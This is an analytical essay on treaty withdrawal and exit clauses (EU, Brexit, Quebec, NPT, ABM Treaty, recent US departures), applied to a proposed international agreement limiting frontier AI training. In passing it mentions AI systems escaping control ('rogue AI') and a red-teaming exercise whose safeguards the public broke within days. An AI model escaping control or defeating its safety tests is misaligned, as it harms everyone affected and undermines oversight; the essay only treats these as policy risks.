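Britain made two kinds of threat to the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In 1974 Harold Wilson's new government said Britain would leave unless it got better terms, and later announced that it had won significant concessions. Margaret Thatcher instead threatened to block legislation, and obtained a two-thirds rebate on Britain's budget payments. *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin 2007) examines when each threat works.

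In his model, a keen state wants deep integration and a reluctant one wants little. Suppose they want 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With a veto, the reluctant state can hold the result to 0.4, which is as far from its preferred level as no integration would be. Without a guaranteed veto, it can demand one and threaten to leave if refused. The keen state then either grants the veto or insists on 0.8. The table shows the outcome, with the loss from a departure measured on the same scale.

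| Cost to the reluctant state if it leaves | Cost to the keen state if the other leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Any | The reluctant state accepts 0.8 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | Above 0.4 | The keen state gives way, and they settle on 0.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | Below 0.4 | The keen state insists, and the other leaves |

In the first row, the reluctant state would be better off if nobody could leave and it had a veto. Thatcher was in this position during the negotiations that led to the Single European Act of 1986. France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain, and she accepted majority voting on the internal market. Slapin treats exclusion as a source of bargaining power in its own right in *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (2009).

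A keen state may still prefer to give every member a permanent veto and rule out exit if it expects to be the reluctant one on a later question. Slapin thinks stable federations can begin this way.

The model assumes that both states know how much harm a departure would do, but in practice they can be badly wrong. In 2007 Slapin considered it highly unlikely that any EU member could credibly threaten to leave, but Britain voted to leave nine years later.

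### Making a departure pay for its damage

Huysmans and Crombez (2019), in *Lessons from Article 50*, argue that an exit clause should include a penalty, so that a member considers the other members' losses when deciding whether to leave.

Suppose one member of a two-member union would gain 2 by leaving, and the other would lose 5. The departure would do more harm than good, but the first member would still leave if there were no penalty. A penalty of 5, paid to the other member, would make it stay. If its circumstances changed and it would gain 8 by leaving, it could pay the 5 and still be 3 better off, and the payment would cover the other member's loss.

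The right penalty for leaving equals the loss to the remaining members, which the founders can't know in advance and which changes over time. The penalty must also be smaller than what a member would lose by leaving without permission. A member that would lose 4 by leaving illegally would do that rather than accept a penalty of 5.

A reader of Huysmans and Crombez's post objected that the Coase theorem makes the penalty unnecessary. According to the theorem, people who can bargain freely reach the efficient result whoever has the legal right. In the first case, the remaining member could pay the other member 3 to stay, and both would gain. But every member would then have a reason to threaten to leave to get paid for staying, as Sunstein feared, and a penalty makes that threat empty.

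Waiting periods and high voting thresholds can also make exit harder without forbidding it. The union of Serbia and Montenegro, formed in 2003, made its members wait three years before they could leave. Montenegro then held a referendum in which independence needed 55 per cent of the vote. It won 55.5 per cent, and Montenegro left peacefully. Nevis can leave its federation with Saint Kitts if two-thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 only 62 per cent did, so it stayed. In both cases the losing side accepted a rule it had known beforehand, though these are small places with little to fight over.

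### Canada's duty to negotiate

Canada's constitution has no secession clause. In October 1995, 50.6 per cent of voters in Quebec voted No on a long and confusing question about pairing sovereignty with a new partnership with Canada. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could have left on its own authority.

In the 1998 Secession Reference, the Supreme Court of Canada said that neither Canadian nor international law gave Quebec a right to secede unilaterally. But if a clear majority in Quebec voted to leave on a clear question, the federal government and the other provinces would have to negotiate in good faith. The negotiations would have to respect federalism, democracy, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. No party would be obliged to reach an agreement, and Quebec could leave lawfully only through a constitutional amendment. The Court left it to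 politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority and a clear question.

In the Clarity Act of 2000, Canada's Parliament gave itself a large part in deciding whether a province has clearly voted to secede. The House of Commons has 30 days to judge whether a province's proposed question is clear. After a vote, it judges whether the majority is clear, considering its size and the turnout. The federal government may not negotiate if the House finds either unclear. The Act also requires negotiators to deal with debts, borders and the claims of Indigenous peoples before ministers propose a constitutional amendment. Quebec's legislature replied with a law that treats 50 per cent plus one vote as enough.

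The Canadian rules avoid much of Sunstein's criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he did not distinguish an explicit right to secede from secession through constitutional amendment. A province that needs an amendment can't credibly threaten to leave next month over a budget. It still has some protection, because the others must negotiate with it if its voters clearly want to leave. The weakness is that one party to the dispute decides whether the vote was clear after seeing the result. Montenegro had less room for this kind of dispute because its threshold was fixed.

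### Brexit and the two-year deadline

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, lets a member leave for any reason. The member notifies the other governments, and the two sides negotiate the terms. If they reach no agreement, EU law stops applying to the member two years after the notification, unless the departing government and all the remaining ones agree to extend the period.

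The threat to leave the European Union gave Britain some bargaining power. In February 2016 the other members offered David Cameron, then prime minister, limits on welfare payments to new arrivals and an exemption from "ever closer union". The offer lapsed when 52 per cent of voters chose to leave that June.

Britain could choose when to give notice, and gave it on 29 March 2017. After that, the deadline mostly helped the EU. The EU insisted on settling Britain's debts, the rights of citizens and the Irish border before it would discuss trade, and Britain gave in on the first day of talks. It later agreed to pay what its government estimated at £35 billion to £39 billion.

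The side that would lose less if time ran out without a deal gets the better terms. Suppose Britain would lose 10 by leaving without a deal and the rest of the EU would lose 4. A deal saves 14 in total. If they split the saving equally, each does 7 better than without a deal, so Britain loses 3 and the EU gains 3. About 45 per cent of British exports went to the EU in 2018, while most other members, with Ireland the main exception, depended much less on trade with Britain.

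The deadline was also less firm than it looked. The British parliament rejected the agreement three times in early 2019, and the EU extended the period three times because it did not want a chaotic departure either. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that Britain could cancel its notice without anyone's permission, but Britain never did, and it left on 31 January 2020.

No other member has given notice to leave the EU since Britain did. Marine Le Pen's party in France, which had wanted to leave the euro, dropped the plan. The freedom to leave may have made the EU more stable, because other members saw what Britain lost by leaving. That would fit Huysmans and Crombez's view that a costly exit clause need not encourage exits, although one departure is not much evidence.

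### A government that keeps its territory

Secession is dangerous largely because two governments claim the same land. If the United States left an AI agreement, no territory would be in dispute. Ginsburg's finding about violence, and the hope that an exit clause will prevent a civil war, therefore have little bearing on AI treaties.

The drafters of an AI treaty also can't prevent departures by saying nothing about them, since any member could stop complying. They can only influence how much a member loses by leaving. The threat of leaving that Buchanan and Faith describe is therefore always present, and it protects a member as long as being outside the treaty is tolerable. The right to leave protects nobody if members punish outsiders for the same conduct that they forbid among themselves.

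Chen and Ordeshook's result still holds and probably becomes more important, because governments with no court above them need some way to know which departures the others will punish, and a clause agreed in advance can provide it. Members can enforce only part of Huysmans and Crombez's penalty. They can collect it from money the leaver has deposited or by withholding chips it has ordered, but they can't force a country like the United States to pay the rest.

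### A few powerful members

In the model by Leventoglu and colleagues, the weaker state gets a better offer because the dominant state would lose the benefits of union if the weaker one left, a loss of 3.9 a year in the example. Australia trains no frontier models, so its departure from an AI agreement would make Americans only slightly less safe, and the United States would offer little to prevent it. The Netherlands would have more influence because the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines is Dutch. For most small countries, a right to leave makes joining less risky but doesn't give them much say over the rules.

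If the United States or China left, by contrast, the other members could lose most of the agreement's value, while the leaver might lose little. In Slapin's terms, the others would have to give way to a reluctant superpower. Sunstein's fear of blackmail applies fully here, because the strongest members would be making the threats.

A deadline like Article 50's would also help the leaver. Suppose the United States would lose 4 if the agreement collapsed, and the other members would lose 10. With the same equal split as before, the others would now pay the United States 3 to avoid a collapse.

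An easy exit may not be worth much to the two powers themselves. Leventoglu and colleagues found that a right to leave changes nothing when power is fairly even and the union is valuable. In Slapin's model, a veto can protect a reluctant state better than an exit can. The MIRI draft, for example, gives both powers a veto over changes to the rules. Each could therefore accept a slow and costly exit for itself in return for the same limit on the other.

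Bolton and Roland's result carries over, except that the loss from separation depends on how dangerous a government thinks it would be. The countries with frontier developers are like the rich region, since they would give up the most under a common limit on training. They would tolerate a rule they disliked if they thought a collapse of the agreement could be disastrous for them. A government that doubted the danger would be like the region that loses only 1 per cent by separating, and there might be no rule that both it and a worried government would accept.

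### Harm that nobody can undo

All these models assume that states can carry on after their union breaks up. In the model by Leventoglu and colleagues, each state goes back to producing 10 a year. But a country that left an AI agreement might build a system that harmed everyone, including the members that stayed.

The possibility of catastrophe undermines the idea of efficient exit, in which a government may leave if it pays for the expected harm to the other members. Suppose leaving is worth 50 to a government but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do 100,000 worth of harm to the others. The expected harm is 1,000, so the penalty should be 1,000. If the others can withhold only 30 worth of chips, the government will leave because it still gains 20. Even a penalty of 1,000 would cover only 1% of the damage if the catastrophe happened.

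Mistakes also matter much more with AI, because rejoining a treaty would not bring an escaped AI system back under control, whereas Britain can apply to rejoin the EU. In the 2025 model, the threat to leave is safe because each side knows exactly what the other will accept. Real governments can misjudge, as Cameron did when he called a referendum he expected to win. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that some government left an AI agreement through such a misjudgement, the chance of at least one departure in 20 years would be about 33 per cent.

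Sunstein's point about long-term sacrifice is strongest for Plan A, under which the United States would publish its research and give up a lead that it can't recover. The US government would hesitate if China could take the research and leave the following year. Bowen, Broz and Schneider conclude from a model of trade policy that international organisations which put sovereignty first can never make governments take full account of the harm they do to one another. If that is also true of AI, a treaty that keeps exit easy for everyone can't remove all the danger it was meant to remove.

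A right to leave still has benefits for countries whose departure would endanger nobody. An AI agreement could let Australia leave quickly, making it less risky for Australians to join, while keeping departure slow and expensive for any country with frontier developers. The two powers could resent the stricter terms, but each has more to fear from the other's sudden departure than from Australia's.

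Making exit difficult could also trap both powers in a bad rule. If a limit on training turned out to block useful medical models without reducing risk, one government's veto could keep it in force. An expiry date would prevent this, but if the rule lapses unless both governments renew it, either can leave easily on that date by declining to renew.

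## When a jurisdiction would withdraw

Most governments will stay in an agreement only while they expect to be at least as well off inside it as outside. Economists call this the participation condition. It applies to each member separately, so a member can have good reason to leave an agreement that benefits the members as a group.

### Leaving a union that is worth having

This happens in the earlier example of jurisdictions A and B. A unit of protection is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and half of each jurisdiction's effort also protects the other (k = 0.5). The best uniform rule requires 3 units of effort from each.

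| | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Best uniform rule | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under the uniform rule, A gets protection worth 4.5 and spends 4.5 on its own effort. If it leaves, it cuts its effort from 3 units to 1, which saves 4 but loses protection worth 2. B would choose 3 units of effort even on its own, so A keeps the protection it gets from B's effort. A therefore leaves, although the total value to A and B is higher if it stays.

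B could pay A to stay. The union is worth 3 to B, so any payment between 2 and 3 leaves both at least as well off as they were apart. A would also stay if leaving cost it at least 2, for example in lost trade. But its welfare would then be 0, and it would refuse to join if it foresaw this, unless countries that never joined faced the same cost.

A weaker rule would not solve the problem. The uniform rule that A likes best gives it only 1.125, and the best tailored rules give it the same. Outside the union, A benefits from half of B's effort without giving anything in return, and no rule in the example gives A as much as that unless B adds a payment.

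Spillovers justify a common rule, but larger ones also give the less worried member more reason to leave it. If all of each jurisdiction's effort protected the other, the best uniform rule would still give A 0, while A would get 3.5 on its own. B would gain 8.5 from the union, more than enough to pay A the 3.5. A union may therefore depend on payments between members.

In an AI agreement, the United States could be the less worried member, and Australia could be among the members that had to pay it. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid poorer countries to comply, but voters would probably be less willing to pay the richest country.

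### The temptation of a breakout

A only saves money by leaving. A government that left an AI agreement might also hope for a breakout to a decisive AI lead. It would weigh that prospect against the risks, and a simple version of the decision is that it leaves if

(1 − q)G − qL − M − rH > 0.

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the others stop the breakout | Varies |
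| G | Gain if the breakout succeeds | 100 |
| L | Loss if the others stop it | 40 |
| M | Loss of access to chips and markets | 10 |
| r | Chance of catastrophe that leaving adds | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| H | Harm of a catastrophe to the government's own country | 400 |

The values are invented. If the government thinks leaving adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, rH is 20 and leaving is worth 70 − 140q, so it leaves if q is below 0.5. If it thinks leaving adds 15 points, rH is 60 and leaving is worth 30 − 140q, so it leaves only if q is below about 0.21. Above 22.5 points, it would stay even if nobody could stop it from leaving.

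Belief in the danger therefore removes much of the need for inspectors and sanctions. By comparison, doubling the loss of chips and markets from 10 to 20 lowers the first threshold only from 0.5 to 0.43. That result depends on the values used, but it would hold whenever a government thought both the prize and the possible disaster were much larger than its trade.

The formula makes two important simplifications. It counts the added risk of catastrophe in full even if the others stop the project, on the assumption that an attempt could start a race anyway. If only a successful breakout could cause a catastrophe, the thresholds would be about 0.58 and 0.38. The formula also treats staying in the agreement as worth zero, which is wrong if a member is falling behind someone who ignores the rules.

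H includes only the harm to the government's own country, so a government could satisfy the formula and leave even if its departure would make the world as a whole much worse off.

### Who leaves international organisations

No AI agreement of this kind exists, so no government has left one. The closest large body of evidence comes from the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University, who compiled a list of departures from international organisations since 1914. They included only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They searched a database of news reports and added evidence from archives, organisations' staff and other research.

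*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 488 exits by the end of 2022 among 534 organisations and 198 countries. According to the political science website Good Authority, 387 of these were withdrawals, by 127 countries from 90 organisations. The other 101 were suspensions, mostly after coups or rigged elections. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested statistically which conditions correlated with withdrawal, then studied individual cases through interviews and archives.

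Countries were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members and when their power was declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain the second result by arguing that a declining country will have even less influence later, so it has reason to force a confrontation now, while a rising country can wait.

Populism and nationalism did not predict withdrawal. Many nationalist governments complain about international organisations but stay in them. Critics object that this finding relied on party platforms, and a leader can be more nationalist than his party. Studies also disagree about whether organisations with greater authority see more withdrawals. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one study that found they do and another that found no relationship.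 Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no relationship in their own tests.

The researchers attribute two-thirds of withdrawals to a wish to negotiate change, and estimate that governments carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge each other for foreign mail. It won better terms, particularly on mail from China, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. About half of the countries that leave an organisation later return.

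The finding about preferences fits the participation condition well, since A is a member whose preferences differ from the union's policy. But this difference is evidently not enough to make a member withdraw. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* points out that differing preferences alone would predict many withdrawals that never happen, and looks to domestic politics for an explanation.

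The formula leaves out timing, which matters when power is declining. A government that expects its chance of a successful breakout to shrink has to compare leaving now with leaving later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American government expected to lose that lead even under an agreement, it would have most to gain by leaving early, while the Chinese government would have reason to wait.

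However, rising countries do not always wait. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain or the United States. Japan's navy came to resent the ratio. In December 1934, after the other two countries refused to accept equal limits, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed two years later. An AI agreement that froze China's position behind the United States might cause similar resentment.

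A more basic limit is that the data leave out treaties that have no secretariat of their own, including most arms control treaties. They would also leave out an AI agreement between the United States and China until a third country joined. The typical organisation in the data deals with something like timber or tourism. A country that leaves the timber organisation does not hope to dominate the other members, so G is close to zero. The data are therefore a better guide to withdrawals over everyday political quarrels than to a breakout.

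Countries also rarely leave treaties in general. The United Nations Treaty Series records 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and only 572 cases of a country leaving one unilaterally. But as with compliance, this may be partly because most treaties demand little. Withdrawals from two demanding arms control treaties show more about how a government decides whether to leave when its security is involved.

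### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and so promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work there in 1992, and their samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two further sites. The next month North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

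The UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994, the US government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

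The bargain collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993. Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and that many members, including the United States, have never accepted the withdrawal as valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. No other country has left the treaty.

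Most of the formula's terms favoured leaving. North Korea's rulers thought a bomb might save their government, so G was very high. Other countries could hardly stop the programme without risking a war, so q was low. North Korea also traded little with the countries most likely to punish it, which made M small. Its rulers may even have thought r was negative, because they expected a bomb to make an attack on them less likely. A government that trusted its own AI developers more than a rival's could reason the same way about superintelligence.

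Relying on a notice period is risky because a member can break the treaty before giving notice. North Korea apparently did this, and it gave notice only after inspectors found evidence of the breach. Good inspections can therefore provoke a withdrawal as well as prevent one. A member that inspectors have caught may lose trade whether it stays or leaves, in which case M no longer discourages it from leaving. In the example with the lower risk of catastrophe, removing M raises the threshold for q from 0.5 to 0.57.

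North Korea also gained from its first notice of withdrawal. The 1994 agreement gave it oil and a promise of reactors for stopping work that the treaty already restricted. This fits the view of withdrawal as a bargaining tool and is close to the blackmail that Sunstein feared. If the members of an AI agreement rewarded the first country to threaten to leave, others would see that such threats can work.

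### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its supporters reasoned that neither country would start a nuclear war if it could not block the retaliation, and that neither would need more missiles to overcome the other's defences. From the mid-1970s, it allowed each country one site with up to 100 interceptors. It is perhaps the closest of the treaties considered here to a limit on AI, because two rivals each gave up a technology that might have given them an advantage.

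On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended six months later. Finke quotes his complaint that it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Bush did not base the decision on Russian cheating. North Korea had launched a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the treaty limited American defences against North Korean missiles but not the missiles themselves.

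The change of government also contributed to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In September 2000, Bill Clinton had put off a decision on a national missile defence, partly because allies and Russia objected. George W. Bush had campaigned for such a defence, and he brought in officials who had wanted for years to leave the treaty.

Leaving the ABM Treaty seemed to carry little risk for the United States in 2001. Russia had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union, and its economy was weak. Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. In June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an earlier treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several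 warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. A government estimating the consequences of withdrawal in 2002 would have had great difficulty accounting for weapons that appeared 16 years later.

The US decision in 2001 to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty doesn't fit the statistical finding that declining countries tend to leave agreements. The United States was near the peak of its relative power, while Russia was declining. A strong member may leave because no one can punish it for leaving, and a weak one because it expects to get weaker. An AI agreement between two powers would need to hold in both situations.

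### The American departures of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and, for the second time, the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both departures took effect in January 2026. In February 2025 he also ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the country belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). That July the government announced that it would also leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, on 31 December 2026.

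The review led to a list of 66 international bodies on 7 January 2026, but Good Authority counts only six of them as formal organisations. Many of the others are forums, funds or programmes, and some, such as the United Nations University (which published the researchers' 2026 brief), have no member states, so the United States has no membership to withdraw. Six is still far more than usual, because the United States had previously left only 18 such organisations in its history and never more than two in a year.

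These departures track elections closely. Trump gave notice to the WHO in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before the one-year notice period ended. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and left again five years later. It left UNESCO under Trump at the end of 2018 and returned under Biden in 2023. The White House's views changed far more between those dates than the WHO or UNESCO did.

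Party is only part of the explanation. Ronald Reagan gave notice in 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO, and George W. Bush, also a Republican, brought the country back in 2003. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute that return partly to reforms at the agency and partly to Bush's search for international support for the Iraq war. They also link the 2023 return to fear that China would gain influence at UNESCO in America's absence.

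The United States has stayed in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote. It has also stayed in NATO, which Trump threatened to leave in 2018. According to the researchers, the government is leaving smaller bodies where it has less influence. This supports the case for giving the United States a veto in an AI agreement, as the MIRI draft does, because a government has less reason to leave a body whose decisions it can block.

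It is hard to say how much damage the departures have done. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that other governments and investors trust a country less after it leaves an organisation. Other researchers found that countries which leave economic organisations are less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement in the following year. But these are averages over many countries, and governments that want access to American markets or protection may have little choice but to deal with the United States. M may therefore be much smaller for the United States than for Australia.

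No other government has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, but Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow it out of the WHO. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals are isolated, but that a powerful country's withdrawal makes others more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. A founding member's exit also raises the risk that an organisation will collapse. If the United States and China were the only essential members of an agreement, the departure of either would remove most of the other's reason to stay.

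The high rate at which states return after withdrawing is less reassuring for AI than for UNESCO. The United States was outside UNESCO for almost 19 years after Reagan's withdrawal and for more than four after Trump's. Heritage and school programmes could withstand an absence that long, but AI companies would keep training models while their country was outside an agreement.

### A rival outside the agreement

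Finke describes a representative case of how an AI agreement would come under strain. A non-signatory that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members, and begins building a data centre to house the chips. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 12 months, and that the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. Members could therefore have very little time to react. This repeats the ABM problem, in which a third country defeats an agreement that the original parties have kept.

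An outside rival makes staying in the agreement less attractive. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of a breakout that would leave a member worse off by 100, and the member could prevent this by leaving and racing ahead. Staying is then worth −30 instead of 0. In the earlier example, the member would leave if q were below about 0.71 when it thinks leaving adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and below about 0.43 when it thinks leaving adds 15. The agreement would need much better policing to hold together.

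The members might do better to act together against the newcomer. They could refuse it chips, offer it models and a share of the benefits if it joins, or raise their own limit by the same amount at the same time. Finke expects members to put pressure on outsiders, since a catastrophe would affect them too. These measures would probably work on a small country that imports its chips, but they would work much less well if a cheap new training method let a dozen countries reach the limit with ordinary hardware.

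### Suspected cheating

A member may also withdraw because it fears a rival inside the agreement. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, five years after it first publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this and accused the United States of its own violations. Trump also complained that China, which was never a party, was free to build the same missiles. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and also accused the United States of not complying. That treaty expired in February 2026.

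In both cases the accused government rejected the charge, and no common court decided who was right. Similar disputes over AI could be more frequent, because a secret training run would be harder to identify than a missile test.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the other power is cheating. Intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 80 per cent of the years when it cheats and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of the years when it doesn't. An alarm would occur about once every seven years and would be correct only about 30 per cent of the time. A government that left after every alarm would usually destroy an agreement that the other side had kept.

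If inspections cut the chance of a mistaken alarm to 1 per cent a year, alarms would occur about once in 20 years, and about 80 per cent of them would be correct. The agreement would last longer, but each alarm would be much harder to dismiss. A government might withdraw after one even if the breach was small, such as 300 unregistered chips at a single site. The members would therefore need a response short of withdrawal that the injured government considered adequate.

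### A change of government

A new government may leave even if the other members' behaviour, the technology, the inspectors and the penalties have not changed. Suppose the chance that others would stop a breakout is 0.4. A president who thinks that leaving adds 15 points to the chance of catastrophe stays, because leaving would be worth −26. If the next president thinks it adds only 5 points, leaving is worth 14, so that president leaves.

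American presidents can usually take the country out of treaties without asking Congress, as Bush did in 2001. In December 2023, Congress passed a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, although no court has decided whether such a law can bind a president. A president hostile to the agreement could also formally stay in it but stop enforcing it.

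Chinese leaders would know all this when they negotiated. If they expected the next American president to withdraw, they would have reason to keep a secret project ready, and evidence of that project would make the president more likely to withdraw. China has no competitive elections that could bring such a reversal on a known date, but outsiders would find a Chinese reversal harder to predict.

### Fading belief in the danger

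Even a government that stays in office can change its mind about the risk. Finke expects governments' assessments of AI to change faster than their views in other areas of policy. This could weaken support for strict agreements, which have depended on strong beliefs about danger. Finke credits such beliefs with persuading governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. John F. Kennedy, for example, reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

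An AI agreement that worked could weaken the beliefs it depended on. Suppose a government gives equal weight to two theories. Under the alarming theory, leaving adds 25 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and even the models the agreement permits cause a serious accident in 10 per cent of years. Under the reassuring theory, leaving adds 5 points, and serious accidents happen in 1 per cent of years. The government therefore starts out expecting leaving to add 15 points. After ten years without a serious accident, it would give the alarming theory a weight of about 28 per cent, and the expected increase would fall to about 11 points. It would then leave if q were below 0.34, whereas at first it would have left only if q were below 0.21.

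That reasoning depends on the assumption that accidents with permitted models reveal much about stronger ones. Finke considers a lack of incidents under the limits weak evidence that development without limits would be safe. The limits themselves might have prevented incidents. But a president under pressure from AI companies may find ten years without an incident more persuasive than a warning about models nobody has built.

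Finke expects opinions about AI risk to converge as the dangers become more apparent, which would make an agreement more stable. A strict limit on training could slow this convergence by preventing the most informative models from being built. The members could partly make up for this by running joint experiments on permitted models to test how dangerous behaviour changes as models become more capable. The results might also show that the original fears were exaggerated, and then a government that wanted to relax the limits would be right.

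## Withdrawal terms in proposed AI agreements

If an AI agreement had no withdrawal terms, general treaty law would apply. Most of that law is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

### If the agreement has no exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave a treaty in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a country leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The country must then give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights,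 which has no exit clause. The UN replied that withdrawal would require the consent of every other party, and North Korea is still a party.

Article 62 lets a country leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances when they agreed, and would now face radically different obligations. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A court might well reject that argument, because anyone who negotiates limits on AI will have thought about outsiders. The International Court of Justice has also applied the rule strictly. In 1997 it refused to let Hungary out of a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, although communism had fallen in the meantime.

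No court could make the United States or China stay in an AI agreement. Withdrawal terms matter because they help other governments decide whether a departure is lawful or a breach they may punish.

### The arms-control clause

Arms control treaties usually include a withdrawal clause that dates from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It allows a country to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The country that wants to leave therefore judges for itself whether it has met the condition. Some treaties also require it to explain its reasons to the UN Security Council, but it can leave without the Council's approval.

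The notice period varies much more than the wording.

| Agreement | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Explanation to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Explanation to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Explanation to the Security Council |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Explanation to the other party |
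| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Explanation to the other party |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 1 year | No reason needed |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 1 year | A country at war must wait until the war ends |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936; one country's notice ended the treaty for all |

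Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X says three. He also writes that Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty after 24 years. Article XXIII kept that treaty in force until 31 December 1936, and Japan's notice ended it on that date, less than 15 years after it was signed.

"Exit, No Exit" (2010), by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, analyses the exit clauses of international agreements. Finke compared his proposed four-month notice period with those in 86 of these agreements and found that it fell at the 28th percentile, so roughly 70 per cent required at least as much notice. Several of the main weapons treaties require less than four months. Governments seem to want to be able to leave quickly when their security is at stake, which is also when a sudden departure most frightens the other members.

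### Finke's five years and four months

Finke describes a hypothetical agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train a model. A few countries outside the agreement would still have some ability to build frontier AI. The agreement would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

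The idea comes from the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments promised to study the problem, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than ozone loss, Finke would set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

He has good reason to wait, since nobody yet knows how to write those conditions. He describes an AI system whose testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first test would have been met before the system was safe.

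The five-year term also gives members a way out. A member that wanted to leave in the fifth year could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and would not have to claim an extraordinary event. Finke admits that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race.

A member could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke matches the notice period to the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre. A member that gave notice on the day an outsider began building one could therefore exceed the cap as soon as the outsider was ready to train.

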